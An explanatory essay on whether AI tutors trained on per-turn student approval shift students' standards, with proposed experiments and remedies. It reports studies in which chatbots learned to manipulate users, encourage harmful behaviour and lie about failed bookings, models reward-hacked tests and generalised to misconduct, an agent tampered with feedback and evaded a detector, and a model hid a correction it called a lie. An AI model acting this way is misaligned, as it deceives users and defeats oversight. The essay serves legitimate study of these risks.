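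The choice of method makes little difference for the analogies in the shared-probability model. If the tutor uses analogies half the time, they make up about 52% of its approved explanations, so imitating those explanations makes analogies slightly more common. The tipping point is again 1/3. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) argues more generally that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers approximates a policy-gradient update.

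The methods can differ over a remark that has no effect on the rating it receives. Suppose the tutor sometimes ends an explanation with "The main thing is to have a picture of it". The student rates that explanation the same with or without the remark, but hearing it makes her easier to please later. If the tutor adds the remark with probability *q*, the expected policy-gradient update on that turn is proportional to:

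*q*(1 − *q*) × (average approval with the remark − average approval without it)

The difference is zero, so the remark gets no expected credit. This holds in every state the student might be in, so it still holds when all turns share the same weights. The remark could still become more or less common by chance. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) describes a similar effect in training on whole trajectories, where routine turns add noise to the update but no expected signal.

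Filtering the current tutor's own fresh explanations gives the remark no expected credit either. The result changes if the developer pools data from several versions of the tutor. Suppose one version always adds the remark and another never does, and each has 100 three-turn conversations. On turn one, 60% of students approve of either version. On turns two and three, approval stays at 60% among students who haven't heard the remark but rises to 80% among those who have. The first version supplies 220 approved explanations and the second 180, so the remark appears in 55% of approved explanations, compared with half of all explanations. A tutor that imitates this set without distinguishing turns will use the remark 55% of the time, including on turn one.

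The filter kept the remark because it appeared in conversations with students who were already easier to please. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why this can happen. Fine-tuning on positive examples makes a model imitate the reward-weighted data, whichever model produced it. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a related failure, in which a system that learns from high-reward runs sometimes copies a gamble that happened to succeed, even when a safe action would always have earned the same reward, and more data doesn't fix this.

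Training only on correct answers can skew the data heavily toward easy problems. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, fine-tuned a small model on its own correct answers to 100 counting problems, 34 of which were hard for it. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept came from the hard problems. Chaudhry compared this with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. On hard test problems, the original model got 29% right, the fine-tuned versions 23% to 30%, and the GRPO versions 41% to 58%. In tutoring, students who are easy to please would likewise supply most of the approved explanations.

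Li and colleagues show algebraically why it helps to compare replies made from the same state. They split the amount by which a conversation's score exceeds the average into the contribution of a particular reply, the effect of the state that earlier turns had produced, and chance after the reply. Comparing several replies from the same state removes the effect of the earlier turns. The tutor can't make this comparison directly with a live student, because reading one explanation may change how the student judges the next. The developer would need closely matched students or a program that predicts the student's ratings.

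Even perfect comparisons wouldn't stop analogies from spreading in the shared-probability model. The advantage *w* − 0.5 already compares an analogy with a derivation for the same student at the same moment. By turn three the student really does prefer the analogy, so the update raises the shared probability of using one, including at earlier turns, when students don't yet prefer it.

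## How trained habits can shape standards without being rewarded for it

A language model learns ways of talking before any student rates its explanations. Teachers sometimes tell a class what understanding will feel like, and a model trained on their writing may tell the probability student, "You'll know you've understood when it clicks." If she believes this, she may start to judge explanations by whether they click. Turn-myopic training didn't teach the tutor to make this remark, and may do nothing to stop it.

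### A short-sighted reward doesn't guarantee a short-sighted tutor

*Myopia*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, describes a perfectly myopic agent as one that would work only on the current task, without trying to influence what happens afterwards. Turn-myopic training may not produce a tutor of this kind.

Thinking about later turns can improve the current one. A language model predicts the next move in a chess game better if it works out how the opponent could reply. In tutoring, the student may rate a derivation higher if it already answers the question she was about to ask, so a reward for this turn alone can train a tutor to anticipate the next one. Good teachers also anticipate questions, and the habit becomes a problem only if the tutor would also accept a lower rating now to get higher ratings later.

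A tutor can also affect later turns without anticipating them. Language models first learn by predicting the next word of existing text. A model isn't rewarded for trying to influence that text, which is already fixed, but it does learn to imitate people who were trying to influence others. For example, a teacher might talk about ideas "clicking" to prepare a class for a term of lessons that use analogies, and a model can copy the remark without having the teacher's reason for it.

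AI researchers broadly agree that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking, but they disagree about whether the training is worth using. Ngo, who came up with the propaganda novel example, opposed it. He argued that if a supervisor scores each action by its predicted long-term results, a system does well by working out those results, just as it would under ordinary training. He thought the safety benefit was unproven and the drawback serious, because the supervisor has to predict results they could otherwise wait to observe. He was more open to short-sighted thinking, though he found the idea poorly specified. The critic who raised the circling boat example also doubted that the training would produce such thinking, but valued the training because it makes small mistakes in the feedback less dangerous.

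The 2021 essay *Open Problems with Myopia* considers what would follow if developers could produce a short-sighted agent, one that never gives up anything now for a later benefit. Such an agent would seem to have no reason to deceive its developers, but the essay describes ways it could still act as if it cared about the future. In the main example, pressing a button earns 1 point in the current episode and loses 10 points in the next, so a short-sighted agent should press it.

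The agent might hold back because it expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does. If it holds back, the predecessor probably did too, which saved it 10 points. It might also hold back because it doesn't know when it is acting. If every agent after step 1,000 bore the 10-point loss, and the agent thought it more than 10% likely that it was one of them, pressing would look like a bad bet. Or it might simply have the goal of not pressing the button.

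A tutor with a habit is a lot like an agent whose goal is to avoid pressing the button, even though reasoning about predecessors seems far-fetched for a tutor. A tutor that aims only to finish the current explanation the way explanations usually finish is entirely short-sighted, and it will still tell the student about things clicking.

One commenter on the essay thinks that rewarding the right behaviour is very unlikely to make a model think short-sightedly, and that developers will probably have to constrain its internal workings instead. Researchers have informally tried one such constraint. While a model processes one word, it also prepares for later ones, for example by starting to retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as the name appears. When the researchers stopped training from improving this preparation, a small model lost little accuracy, but larger ones lost more. Even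 a model trained this way could learn the remark about clicking, because it is in the text the model learns to imitate.

Ngo's argument applies best to an expert who forecasts how a lesson will turn out. The student does little forecasting when she presses a rating button, so her ratings give the tutor less reason to work out long-term results. But the tutor can also influence later turns through habits it had before she rated anything.

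### The free-remark argument

The argument that such a habit could cause drift has four steps:

1. The model has learned, from human teachers or from other training, to make remarks that set expectations.
2. Such a remark doesn't lower the student's approval on the turn when she hears it.
3. Training removes only what it penalises.
4. The remark therefore survives training, and hearing it changes the student's standard.

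None of this requires an incentive to change her standard, or a tutor that thinks about later turns. But each step could fail.

A developer can easily check whether a model makes such remarks by generating a few hundred explanations before training starts and counting the remarks. No such counts seem to have been published, but there is good evidence that models carry over another conversational habit, sycophancy, from their earlier training.

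*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) tested how long 17 models would hold a position while a user kept pressing them to change it. Alignment tuning, which is meant to make models helpful and harmless, made them give in more. Larger models and models trained to reason resisted better.

A short test can miss much of this habit. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) found that sycophancy was already present in single exchanges and got worse over longer conversations. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, used a language model to play a user who was sure of something false and produced a new argument on every turn, for up to 25 turns. They ran this on 100 questions that each contained a false assumption. GPT-5.6 Terra had failed to maintain the correct position in 25% of conversations by turn 5 and in 65% by turn 25. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures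 were 51% and 97%. (In 2% and 6% of conversations respectively, the model hadn't stated the correct position even at the start.)

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) ran a shorter test on tutoring in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*. A scripted student stated a misconception, the tutor answered, the student pushed back, and the tutor answered again. In 14.1% of 4,529 second answers, the tutor endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction. When the student pleaded not to be told she was wrong, GPT-5.2 gave in 18.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 8.9% of the time. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

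These studies tested finished models and didn't train any, so they can't show whether the habit came from rewards for single turns or for longer stretches of conversation. They also measured how a user changes a model, whereas drift is a change in the user. Still, a tutor that softens every correction a student finds uncomfortable might affect her standard too, because she may come to expect a good explanation to match what she already thinks.

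### When a remark is really free

The remark about clicking is one sentence in a much longer explanation, so it may have no noticeable effect on the student's rating. But training can act on very small effects if it continues long enough.

How far it goes depends partly on a common precaution. To keep a model's language from degenerating, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting behaviour. If the tutor's decision to make the remark is independent of everything else it writes, training with this penalty settles at:

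odds of the remark after training = odds before training × e^(*Δ*/*β*)

Here *Δ* is how much the remark changes average approval on the turn where it appears, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the tutor starts by making the remark in half its explanations, and *β* is 0.05.

| Effect of the remark on approval that turn | Share of explanations with the remark after training |
|---|---|
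| −0.10 | 12% |
| −0.01 | 45% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +0.01 | 55% |
| +0.10 | 88% |

A remark that annoys students mostly disappears, and one that pleases them becomes more common. A remark that brings no expected credit or blame stays as common as it was, and one that lowers expected credit by a very small amount becomes only slightly less common. Without the penalty, even the smallest reduction in expected credit would eventually eliminate the remark, but a reduction of 0.01 would take about ten times as long as one of 0.10.

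The remark is neither rewarded nor penalized if the student starts judging explanations by whether they click only from the next one onwards, because it then has no effect on her present rating. But she may apply the new standard immediately. Suppose that, in the two-criteria model, the remark raises her weight on vividness from 0.4 to 0.5 before she rates. Her rating of an analogy then rises from 0.54 to 0.60, while her rating of a derivation falls from 0.64 to 0.60. Turn-myopic training would teach the tutor to add the remark to analogies and leave it out of derivations.

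If the remark raised her weight to 0.6, an analogy with the remark would score 0.66, higher than a plain derivation at 0.64. Training would then favour using the analogy and the remark together, even for a student who began by preferring derivations. An ordinary one-turn reward would be enough to explain that drift, without the free-remark argument.

A remark may also please a student for reasons unrelated to her standard. Being told that understanding will come is reassuring, and she may press "approve" partly for that reason. Remarks that have no effect on approval could therefore be fairly rare. Remarks that please her immediately are more worrying, because training makes them more common.

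### What training removes and what it spreads

A habit can survive training even when the reward favours dropping it, because training can reinforce an alternative only if the model sometimes tries it.

In one run of their loan-application experiment, using ordinary training rather than MONA, Farquhar's team accidentally swapped the sign of a penalty and so rewarded the model for mentioning an applicant's nationality. The results were almost the same as before. The model still hid nationality in other parts of its summaries, although stating it openly would have scored higher. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model so reluctant to mention nationality that it rarely discovered the reward. Likewise, if a tutor ends every explanation with the remark about clicking, training has no explanations without the remark for comparison.

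In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, in four settings, with language models playing the users and rating its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then updated the model and collected new conversations.

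| Setting | Turns scored together | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | 1 | To encourage harmful behaviour when the user would approve |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |
| Booking tickets | 2 | To lie about failed bookings, or talk users out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | 2 | To play down the risks so that users went ahead |

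A one-turn reward was enough to produce serious harm. The chatbot at first gave mostly sensible answers, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users in behaviour such as gambling and theft. In the therapy setting, this still happened when only 2% of users would reward it. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else.

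In the two-turn settings, the researchers scored each conversation by averaging both turns, then trained the chatbot on all its replies in the highest-scoring conversations. An early reply could therefore get credit for a good rating on the next turn. In the advice setting, the researchers had arranged for users who took the risk to have a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Of the four settings, this one is the closest to a tutor that prepares a student to approve, but its reward wasn't turn-myopic.

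Williams and colleagues also tried rewards covering up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with rewards covering one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is poor evidence that longer rewards are no more dangerous.

These chatbots had learned to please users, so the experiment doesn't test remarks that earn no reward. It does show that habits transfer to topics the chatbots hadn't met in training, and sometimes to entirely different settings. For example, the chatbot trained to give advice about risky actions also lied consistently about bookings, although it had no training on them.

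The researchers had mixed success in removing the behaviour. When they had another model discard harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to cast doubt on whether the user should book at all. Similarly, if a developer penalised the remark about clicking, a tutor might learn to make the same promise in another way, provided students liked the promise.

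The simulated users rated by the same instructions throughout, so the experiment does not show that users' standards changed. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering" because they thought "tampering" better suited deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in what a user values.

A habit can also spread beyond anything the reward covered. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could get the reward by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. The reward didn't depend on user ratings or a conversation. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also scored worse on tests of misconduct unrelated to programming, including one in which a trading assistant could frame a colleague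 to expand its own role. This repeated a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

Jose and Stastny then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still learned to cheat, but its misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. Tan and colleagues used the same method to keep a model from answering in Spanish elsewhere. The method may not always work, since another team that tried it on cheating models found no measurable benefit.

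These results contradict the idea that unrewarded behaviour stays as it was. How training changes it seems to depend on what the model associates with the rewarded behaviour. If students reward warm, vivid explanations, the tutor may start to talk more like a certain kind of teacher and promise more often that an idea will click, even if no rating ever depended on that promise. Rewarding careful derivations might make the promise rarer without penalising it. Both are guesses from experiments on much worse behaviour, but they mean that a developer can't assume a remark that doesn't affect ratings will stay as frequent as it was before training.

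Asking the tutor about its habits may not help much either. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. The model then described cheating favorably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its average misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A tutor could similarly describe good principles about respecting students' standards and still pick up habits that change those standards.

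The last step of the argument, from the remark to the student's standard, has the least evidence. People's choices can shift when researchers deliberately train them to judge in a particular way, but a passing remark is much weaker than training. If the tutor makes the remark in half of its explanations, the student will hear it about ten times in a twenty-turn conversation, and she may ignore it every time. But she may also get the promised feeling easily. Kasneci and Kasneci cite research on memory to explain why fluent help can make learners too confident. A student who has learned to wait for a click could therefore feel one before she can solve a new problem alone.

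### Telling a habit from a plan

If a tutor often says that understanding will click, it may be repeating something from its training data, or it may be saying so because students who believe it are easier to please later. The student's standard could change just as much either way. But a tutor with a plan would choose whichever remark worked best on each student and look for a substitute if the developer banned it. A habit would be less tailored to each student and probably easier to remove.

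One way to distinguish a habit from a plan to win later approvals is to tell the tutor that the conversation will end after this explanation. The remark should disappear if it was part of a plan, since there would be no later approvals to win, but continue if it is a habit. The test is easy to run because it needs no students. If the notice cut the share of explanations containing the remark from half to a quarter, about 60 explanations with the notice and 60 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

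The result could still mislead. Human teachers probably talk differently at the end of a lesson, and a model that imitates them may leave out the remark without having planned anything. Small changes in framing can also change habits a lot. Hong and colleagues reduced sycophancy in debates by up to 63.8% by having models adopt a third-person perspective. A tutor that did have a plan could also keep to it despite the notice, if it didn't believe the notice or expected the student to come back next week.

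A better test would continue the conversation but change which standard helps the tutor. Suppose a developer tells the tutor that all its remaining explanations must be derivations. A tutor planning for approval would then do better to say, "You'll know you've understood when you can solve a new problem yourself." A tutor acting from habit would probably keep promising that the idea will click.

Even a switch might only mean that the tutor was matching its remarks to the lesson. To check, the developer could tell the tutor that a different tutor will give the derivations and receive the ratings. A tutor that was only matching the lesson would still switch, because the lesson is the same, but one planning for its own approval would no longer have a reason to.

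A model's written reasoning can include a plan that its training never rewarded. Williams and colleagues asked one of their therapy chatbots to explain its motives before answering a man who was tempted to go back to drugs. It wrote that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then encouraged him to take the drug. Its training had rewarded only single replies, so no reward had depended on whether users came back.

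The model may have produced this motive because the prompt called for one, even though it looks like a far-sighted plan produced by a short-sighted reward. The researchers used what they call a very extreme prompt, telling the model to keep asking itself why it wanted each of its goals, and wanting clients to return is a familiar motive in human writing. They also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model really reached its answer.

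Tang and colleagues found that, in models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed turns in which the model gave in. One model had correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, but eventually agreed with the user that the lights weigh the cars. In its reasoning, it called this agreement a lie and planned to add a correction, which it then left out of the reply. Tang and colleagues take such cases to suggest that the model chooses to please the user, although a trained habit of giving way could produce the same reasoning and replies.

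## How to test for drift and reduce it

An experiment with live learners could show whether tutoring changes their judging standards and whether turn-myopic training makes the change larger. It would also have to measure what they learn, since a change in standards can leave a student better or worse off. Of the 88 studies of AI tutoring that Adak and colleagues reviewed, only 10 measured human learning, and only one tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material.

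### An experiment with ten tutors

Researchers could start with ten AI tutors that run on different models or follow different instructions, so that some use analogies often and others rarely. They would save a copy of each tutor, then train the original on live learners' approvals of individual turns.

New learners would then take a ten-turn lesson on conditional probability in one of five groups, assigned at random. Two groups get untrained tutors and two get trained ones. Within each pair, one group keeps the same tutor throughout and the other gets a new tutor, with a new name, on every turn. Each new tutor reads the conversation so far so it can answer follow-up questions. The fifth group studies a textbook for the same amount of time, because ratings can change even without a tutor.

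If drift is weaker when the tutor keeps changing, it probably depends on repeated exposure to one tutor's style or on growing trust in that tutor. If rotating the trained tutors causes as much drift as using one throughout, they may all have learned the same style.

Learners rate the same six anchor explanations before the lesson, after turn five and at the end. Three are analogies and three are derivations, and one of each kind has a flaw, such as a missing step. The anchors cover material the learners already know, so that new knowledge has less effect on the ratings. Learners score each one from 0 to 10 for ease, for understanding and overall. Because grading can give people a standard, a quarter of the learners see the anchors only at the end. Everyone then solves new problems without help, perhaps about unreliable witnesses instead of medical tests. The researchers repeat the anchors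 and the problems a week later, when nobody is tired from the lesson.

| Pattern | Anchor ratings | Unaided problems |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | Change about as much with a tutor as with the textbook | Any result |
| Side-effect drift | Change more with a tutor, but equally before and after its training | Any result |
| Selected drift | Change more with trained tutors than with untrained ones | Any result |
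| Legitimate learning | Flawed anchors lose points and sound ones don't | Scores improve, and still hold a week later |

The last pattern can occur alongside side-effect drift or selected drift, because training could favour tutors that make students stricter. The worrying combination is flawed anchors gaining points while unaided scores stay flat or fall.

Averaging over the ten tutors could hide selected drift. In the shared-probability model, training moves tutors that start above one-third towards analogies and the others towards derivations. Drift would then increase for some tutors and decrease for others, so the average might not change. The researchers should compare each trained tutor with its earlier copy.

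Even a clear difference between the copies wouldn't show what caused it. Learners may already have preferred analogies at the first turn, in which case training would have favoured analogies even if learners' standards hadn't drifted. The researchers could test this by training a third copy of each tutor on ratings from people who hadn't read the earlier explanations. If this copy caused less drift than the second, approvals from learners whose standards had already shifted were probably part of the cause.

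### How many learners it would take

When researchers rated the same idea twice in the data Zhang and colleagues collected, the change between ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points out of 10. If learners' ratings vary about as much, an experiment with a single anchor would need about 310 learners in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in average change at the 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point difference would require about 80 per group.

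The before-rating is less useful than it looks because learners are randomly assigned to tutors, so researchers can also compare the groups' final ratings alone. Based on the same data, this comparison takes about 380 learners per group.

Using six anchors, three analogies and three derivations, helps more. Researchers can detect a change in weights by measuring how much the analogies' scores rose relative to the derivations' scores, which also cancels out any general leniency. If a learner's errors on different anchors correlate at 0.3, about 145 learners per group are enough to detect a relative rise of half a point. This corresponds to a rise of only 0.05 in the weight on vividness in the two-criteria model, which assumed a rise of 0.3 from a single analogy.

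Comparing trained with untrained tutors would therefore take about 290 learners across the four tutored groups. Testing whether changing tutors every turn alters the effect of training by half a point would take four times as many, about 1,160, because it means comparing two differences.

More learners can't make up for too few tutors, because the same training can turn out differently by chance. Q-learning, for example, led to cooperation in only 10 of 30 runs. Suppose the effect of training on drift varies from tutor to tutor with a standard deviation of half a point. This variation alone gives a standard error of half a point with one tutor, however many learners take part, and about 0.16 points with ten tutors.

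All these figures could be wrong for a lesson. The median gap between Zhang and colleagues' two ratings was 23 days. People probably rate more consistently an hour apart, partly because they remember their first rating, but beginners may be less consistent than researchers. A pilot with 50 learners and a textbook would give a better estimate of the noise.

### Seven remedies

If the experiment did find harmful drift, a developer would have several ways to reduce it. They act on different routes.

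| Remedy | How it works | Route it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Context swapping | Tutors trade students after every turn | Selection among versions |
| Fresh judges | People who haven't read the earlier explanations give the ratings | Selection among versions, shared parameters |
| Frozen standard | The student's standard at the start scores every explanation | Selection among versions, shared parameters |
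| Decoupled approval | The rating is for an explanation that the tutor wrote but didn't use | Drift within the rated turn |
| Path-specific objective | An explanation gets no credit for effects that pass through the student's standard | Selection among versions |
| Shift penalty | Predicted drift lowers the score | All of them, if the predictions are good |
| Transfer tests | Students' unaided work decides which version to release | Selection among versions, and habits that harm learning |

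### Swapping tutors between students

In context swapping, Krueger and colleagues run as many copies of the environment as there are agents, and move every agent to the next copy after each step. An agent that cooperates in their prisoner's dilemma then improves the next reward of a rival, the agent that takes its place in that copy.

Swapping worked in their simple tests. Cooperation fell almost to the level seen without an outer loop, although with ten agents and selection on every step it still reached 20%. Swapping also eliminated the Q-learning failures. But in the simulated news site, it did not significantly affect how much readers changed. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site diverge, so a recommender suited to one copy's readers may be wrong for the next. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent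 Incentives* (2022), swapping slowed the change in readers' interests at first. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more change in the end.

Swapping has a further problem in tutoring, where the effect of an earlier explanation depends on the kind that follows. An analogy raises the student's rating of the next analogy but lowers her rating of the next derivation. In the prisoner's dilemma, past cooperation adds one point to the next reward whichever move the agent makes, so swapping spreads the bonus evenly.

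The earlier A/B test compared a tutor that always gives analogies with one that always gives derivations. If the developer instead picks one of the two at random to write each turn, the analogy tutor averages 0.63 and the derivation tutor 0.58. This reduces the analogy tutor's lead from 0.08 to 0.05, but the developer would still choose the analogy tutor, partly because students who have read its analogies rate the other tutor's derivations lower. If analogies only made students more lenient about everything, mixing the tutors this way would have put the derivation tutor ahead.

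A student may also dislike having a new tutor on every turn. Developers could swap tutors only during tests, but in this example swapping fails in tests too.

### Judges who haven't read the earlier turns

The developer could instead show each explanation to a new judge. In the two-criteria model, a new judge who gives vividness a weight of 0.4 scores an analogy at 0.54 and a derivation at 0.64 on every turn. The derivation tutor therefore wins the A/B test, and training moves a tutor with shared parameters towards derivations from any starting point.

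The judge needs to know what the student asked and what she already understands, but shouldn't read the earlier explanations, which could change the judge's standard too. A short summary might be enough, such as "She knows what a false positive is and asks what a second positive test would add." If the student has learned notation, the judge should have learned it too, preferably from a textbook. Otherwise the judge will mark down explanations that are now clear to the student.

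The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Glickman and Sharot's participants judged faces differently after working with a biased AI, while people who worked alone didn't show the bias, so a fresh judge would have noticed the difference. But a judge who rates explanations all day doesn't stay fresh. Zhang and colleagues found that the ideas people had read earlier in the same sitting had no significant effect, which suggests that a judge can safely rate a handful. At five explanations per judge, a developer would need 2,000 judges to rate the 10,000 explanations in a thousand ten-turn conversations.

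The larger drawback is that a stranger can't tell whether an explanation cleared up the student's own confusion. The method trains a tutor to satisfy people like the student instead of the student herself. It also fails if the judges start at 0.6, where they already prefer analogies, or if the explanation changes a judge's standard before the judge finishes reading it.

### Scoring by the standard she started with

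A tutor could hold the student's own standard fixed. Before the lesson, the student rates some anchor explanations, and a program estimates the weights she gives to ease and understanding. Later she scores explanations on those two criteria, and the program combines the scores using her original weights.

People with experience can state such weights fairly well. Zhang and colleagues' participants said in advance how much each quality mattered to them. These weights, applied to their scores for each quality, strongly predicted their overall ratings. An evaluator fitted to the first round of ratings also predicted scores for new ideas much better than one that weighted all qualities equally (an error of 1.86 against 15.35). But a beginner in probability may not have a settled standard to record.

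Freezing the weights prevents drift in how much each criterion counts, but not drift in what the student takes a criterion to mean. Suppose she started with weights of 0.4 on ease and 0.6 on understanding and now cares mostly about ease. If she still gives the smoke-alarm analogy 9 for ease and 3 for understanding, her original weights produce 5.4 and the analogy fails. But if she now takes "understanding" to mean that the answer no longer feels surprising, she gives the analogy 8 for understanding. Her original weights then produce 8.4, and the analogy passes.

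Like the initial-reward objective, a frozen standard works against good changes, such as a learner starting to demand proof. The developer could record the learner's standard again at the start of each lesson, but then any drift from the last lesson would count as her own view.

Current methods for personalising tutors don't account for drift. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) introduces a method that learns a user's preferences from their choices between pairs of answers. It assumes that preferences stay fixed within a session and offers no guarantee if they drift. It also uses completed sessions to learn what users in general prefer, so one student's drift could affect what the next student gets. The tests used a language model to make the choices and did not measure educational outcomes.

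### Rating the explanation she didn't get

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) address actions that distort their own ratings. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the action submitted for approval.

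Suppose that reading an analogy immediately makes the student add 0.2 to whatever she rates next. Under ordinary turn-myopic training, the analogy gets 0.74 instead of 0.54 and beats the derivation's 0.64. With decoupling, the bonus depends on the explanation she received, while the rating is for one drawn separately. On average, the bonus contributes this to the update:

average bonus × average of ∇log π(*k* | *s*)

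Here *k* is the explanation she rates. The second average is always zero, because making some explanations more probable makes others less so. The bonus therefore cancels out, and the derivation is again ahead by 0.10.

The researchers tested this in a three-dimensional game where an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. A policy-gradient agent trained on approval, with a discount factor of zero, tampered in 18%, typically when it came across a block on its way to the apples. Decoupling reduced this to 6%, the same rate as for an agent whose feedback didn't depend on the blocks. The approval came from a program that could already play well, and training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than anyone could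 collect from students.

The proof assumes the distortion adds the same amount to every rating, as a lower pass mark roughly would. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings and fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the ratings of actions like themselves. An analogy that changes the student's weights is one such action. If it moves her from 0.4 to 0.7 at once and the tutor uses analogies half the time, decoupled ratings average 0.63 for analogies and 0.58 for derivations. Training then still favours analogies, and would favour derivations only if the tutor used analogies less than a third of the time.

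Decoupling also doesn't correct drift from earlier turns, because it treats the student's current standard as the right one. In the game, an action had no effect until the agent carried it out, but a student has to read an explanation to rate it, so the explanation can influence her before she gives a rating. Another person could read it for her, but that would make the method a version of fresh judging.

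### Leaving out effects that pass through her standard

Turn-myopic training withholds credit for all later effects, even useful ones. A path-specific objective withholds credit only for later effects that pass through a part of the world the developer has marked as *delicate*, meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what it should be. A tutor could then get credit for teaching notation but none for making the student easier to please.

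In an example from the 2022 paper, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into a river and collect 10 points. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and scores each plan as if the person had stayed put, so the agent takes the long path for 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

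A tutor trained this way might likewise avoid moving a student's standard but use one that has already moved. The student's approval of an analogy on turn three would still count toward the tutor's score for that turn. Because the same parameters produce every turn, the tutor could then learn to use that style on turn one as well. To prevent this, the developer would have to score the whole conversation by a standard fixed before it began.

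Farquhar and colleagues used the objective to choose between recommenders in the news simulation. To estimate what readers' interests would otherwise have been, they tried simulating the interests under a random recommender, assuming a rule for how interests normally develop, and assuming the interests stayed as they were at the start. All three methods slowed the change in readers' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

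None of them stopped the change, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations had some effect. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's side effects are usually harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people encounter many different influences. A beginner working alone with one tutor has less of this protection.

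The method also needs a good model of how standards change, because experiments alone can't separate these effects over more than one step. It may be hard even to decide which effects to leave out. For example, a message showing a student that *n*² + *n* + 41 is not prime at *n* = 40 both gives her a fact and changes what she demands from an explanation.

### Penalising predicted drift

The remedies so far mostly try to remove the reward for causing drift. Carroll and colleagues (2022) penalize drift in recommenders. They train a model on past interactions to predict how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender. They then add up three scores for its recommendations, based on the tastes users would have under this recommender, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items.

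In their simulation, this lowered the long-term recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised its score by users' original tastes from −0.08 to 6.21 and the sum of all three from 6.33 to 16.05. When the researchers trained the recommender on predicted users instead of the true simulated ones, the sum was still 15.52. The myopic recommender's sum rose less, from 9.69 to 12.90, which suggests that a system has to look ahead to avoid drift well.

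Whether the penalty is large enough depends on the length of the tutoring conversation. Suppose the probability student would have kept her weight of 0.4 without the tutor. The three-part score gives three derivations 5.76 and three analogies 5.40. Once her weight has reached 1.0, however, each further analogy adds 1.98, compared with 1.92 per turn for a tutor that has given only derivations. The two totals are equal after nine turns, and in a longer conversation the analogies again score higher unless the developer increases the penalty.

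A penalty also rewards the system for exploiting mistakes in the predictions. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector for tampering that worked almost perfectly on an agent it had not been trained on. When they penalised a new agent according to the detector, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector.

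Carroll and colleagues warn that their scores don't capture everything of value and that nobody should want a system that keeps people's preferences from changing. The penalty would discourage welcome changes unless a developer listed them as acceptable.

### Choosing versions by what students can do alone

A developer can leave student approval out of the final choice between tutor versions and release the one whose students later do best on new problems without help. Making students easier to please would not improve a tutor's results on this test. Schools can run such comparisons. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high-school trial in which students whose AI tutor adapted the order of practice problems scored higher on an unassisted final exam than students given a fixed order.

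Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, used a similar test to train tutors. After a conversation about one maths problem, a simulated student tried a variant with new numbers or a new story. The student could see its own messages but not the tutor's, so a tutor couldn't raise the score just by leaving the answer in the conversation.

The test did not distinguish well between tutors. A small tutor trained on this reward alone gave the solution away in 61% of conversations. Adding penalties for factual errors and for giving solutions away reduced that to 31%, but the student's gain was almost the same in both cases (0.23 and 0.25, where 1 would be the largest possible improvement). Two older tutors that gave solutions away in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while the gains from every competent tutor fell between 0.19 and 0.29. A developer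 who relied on such a test could easily miss a tutor that made students stop checking its answers.

The test also covered only the next problem. After training, the largest tutor never asked the student to work independently, because the benefit would have come after that problem. A test a week after the lesson would count some of that benefit.

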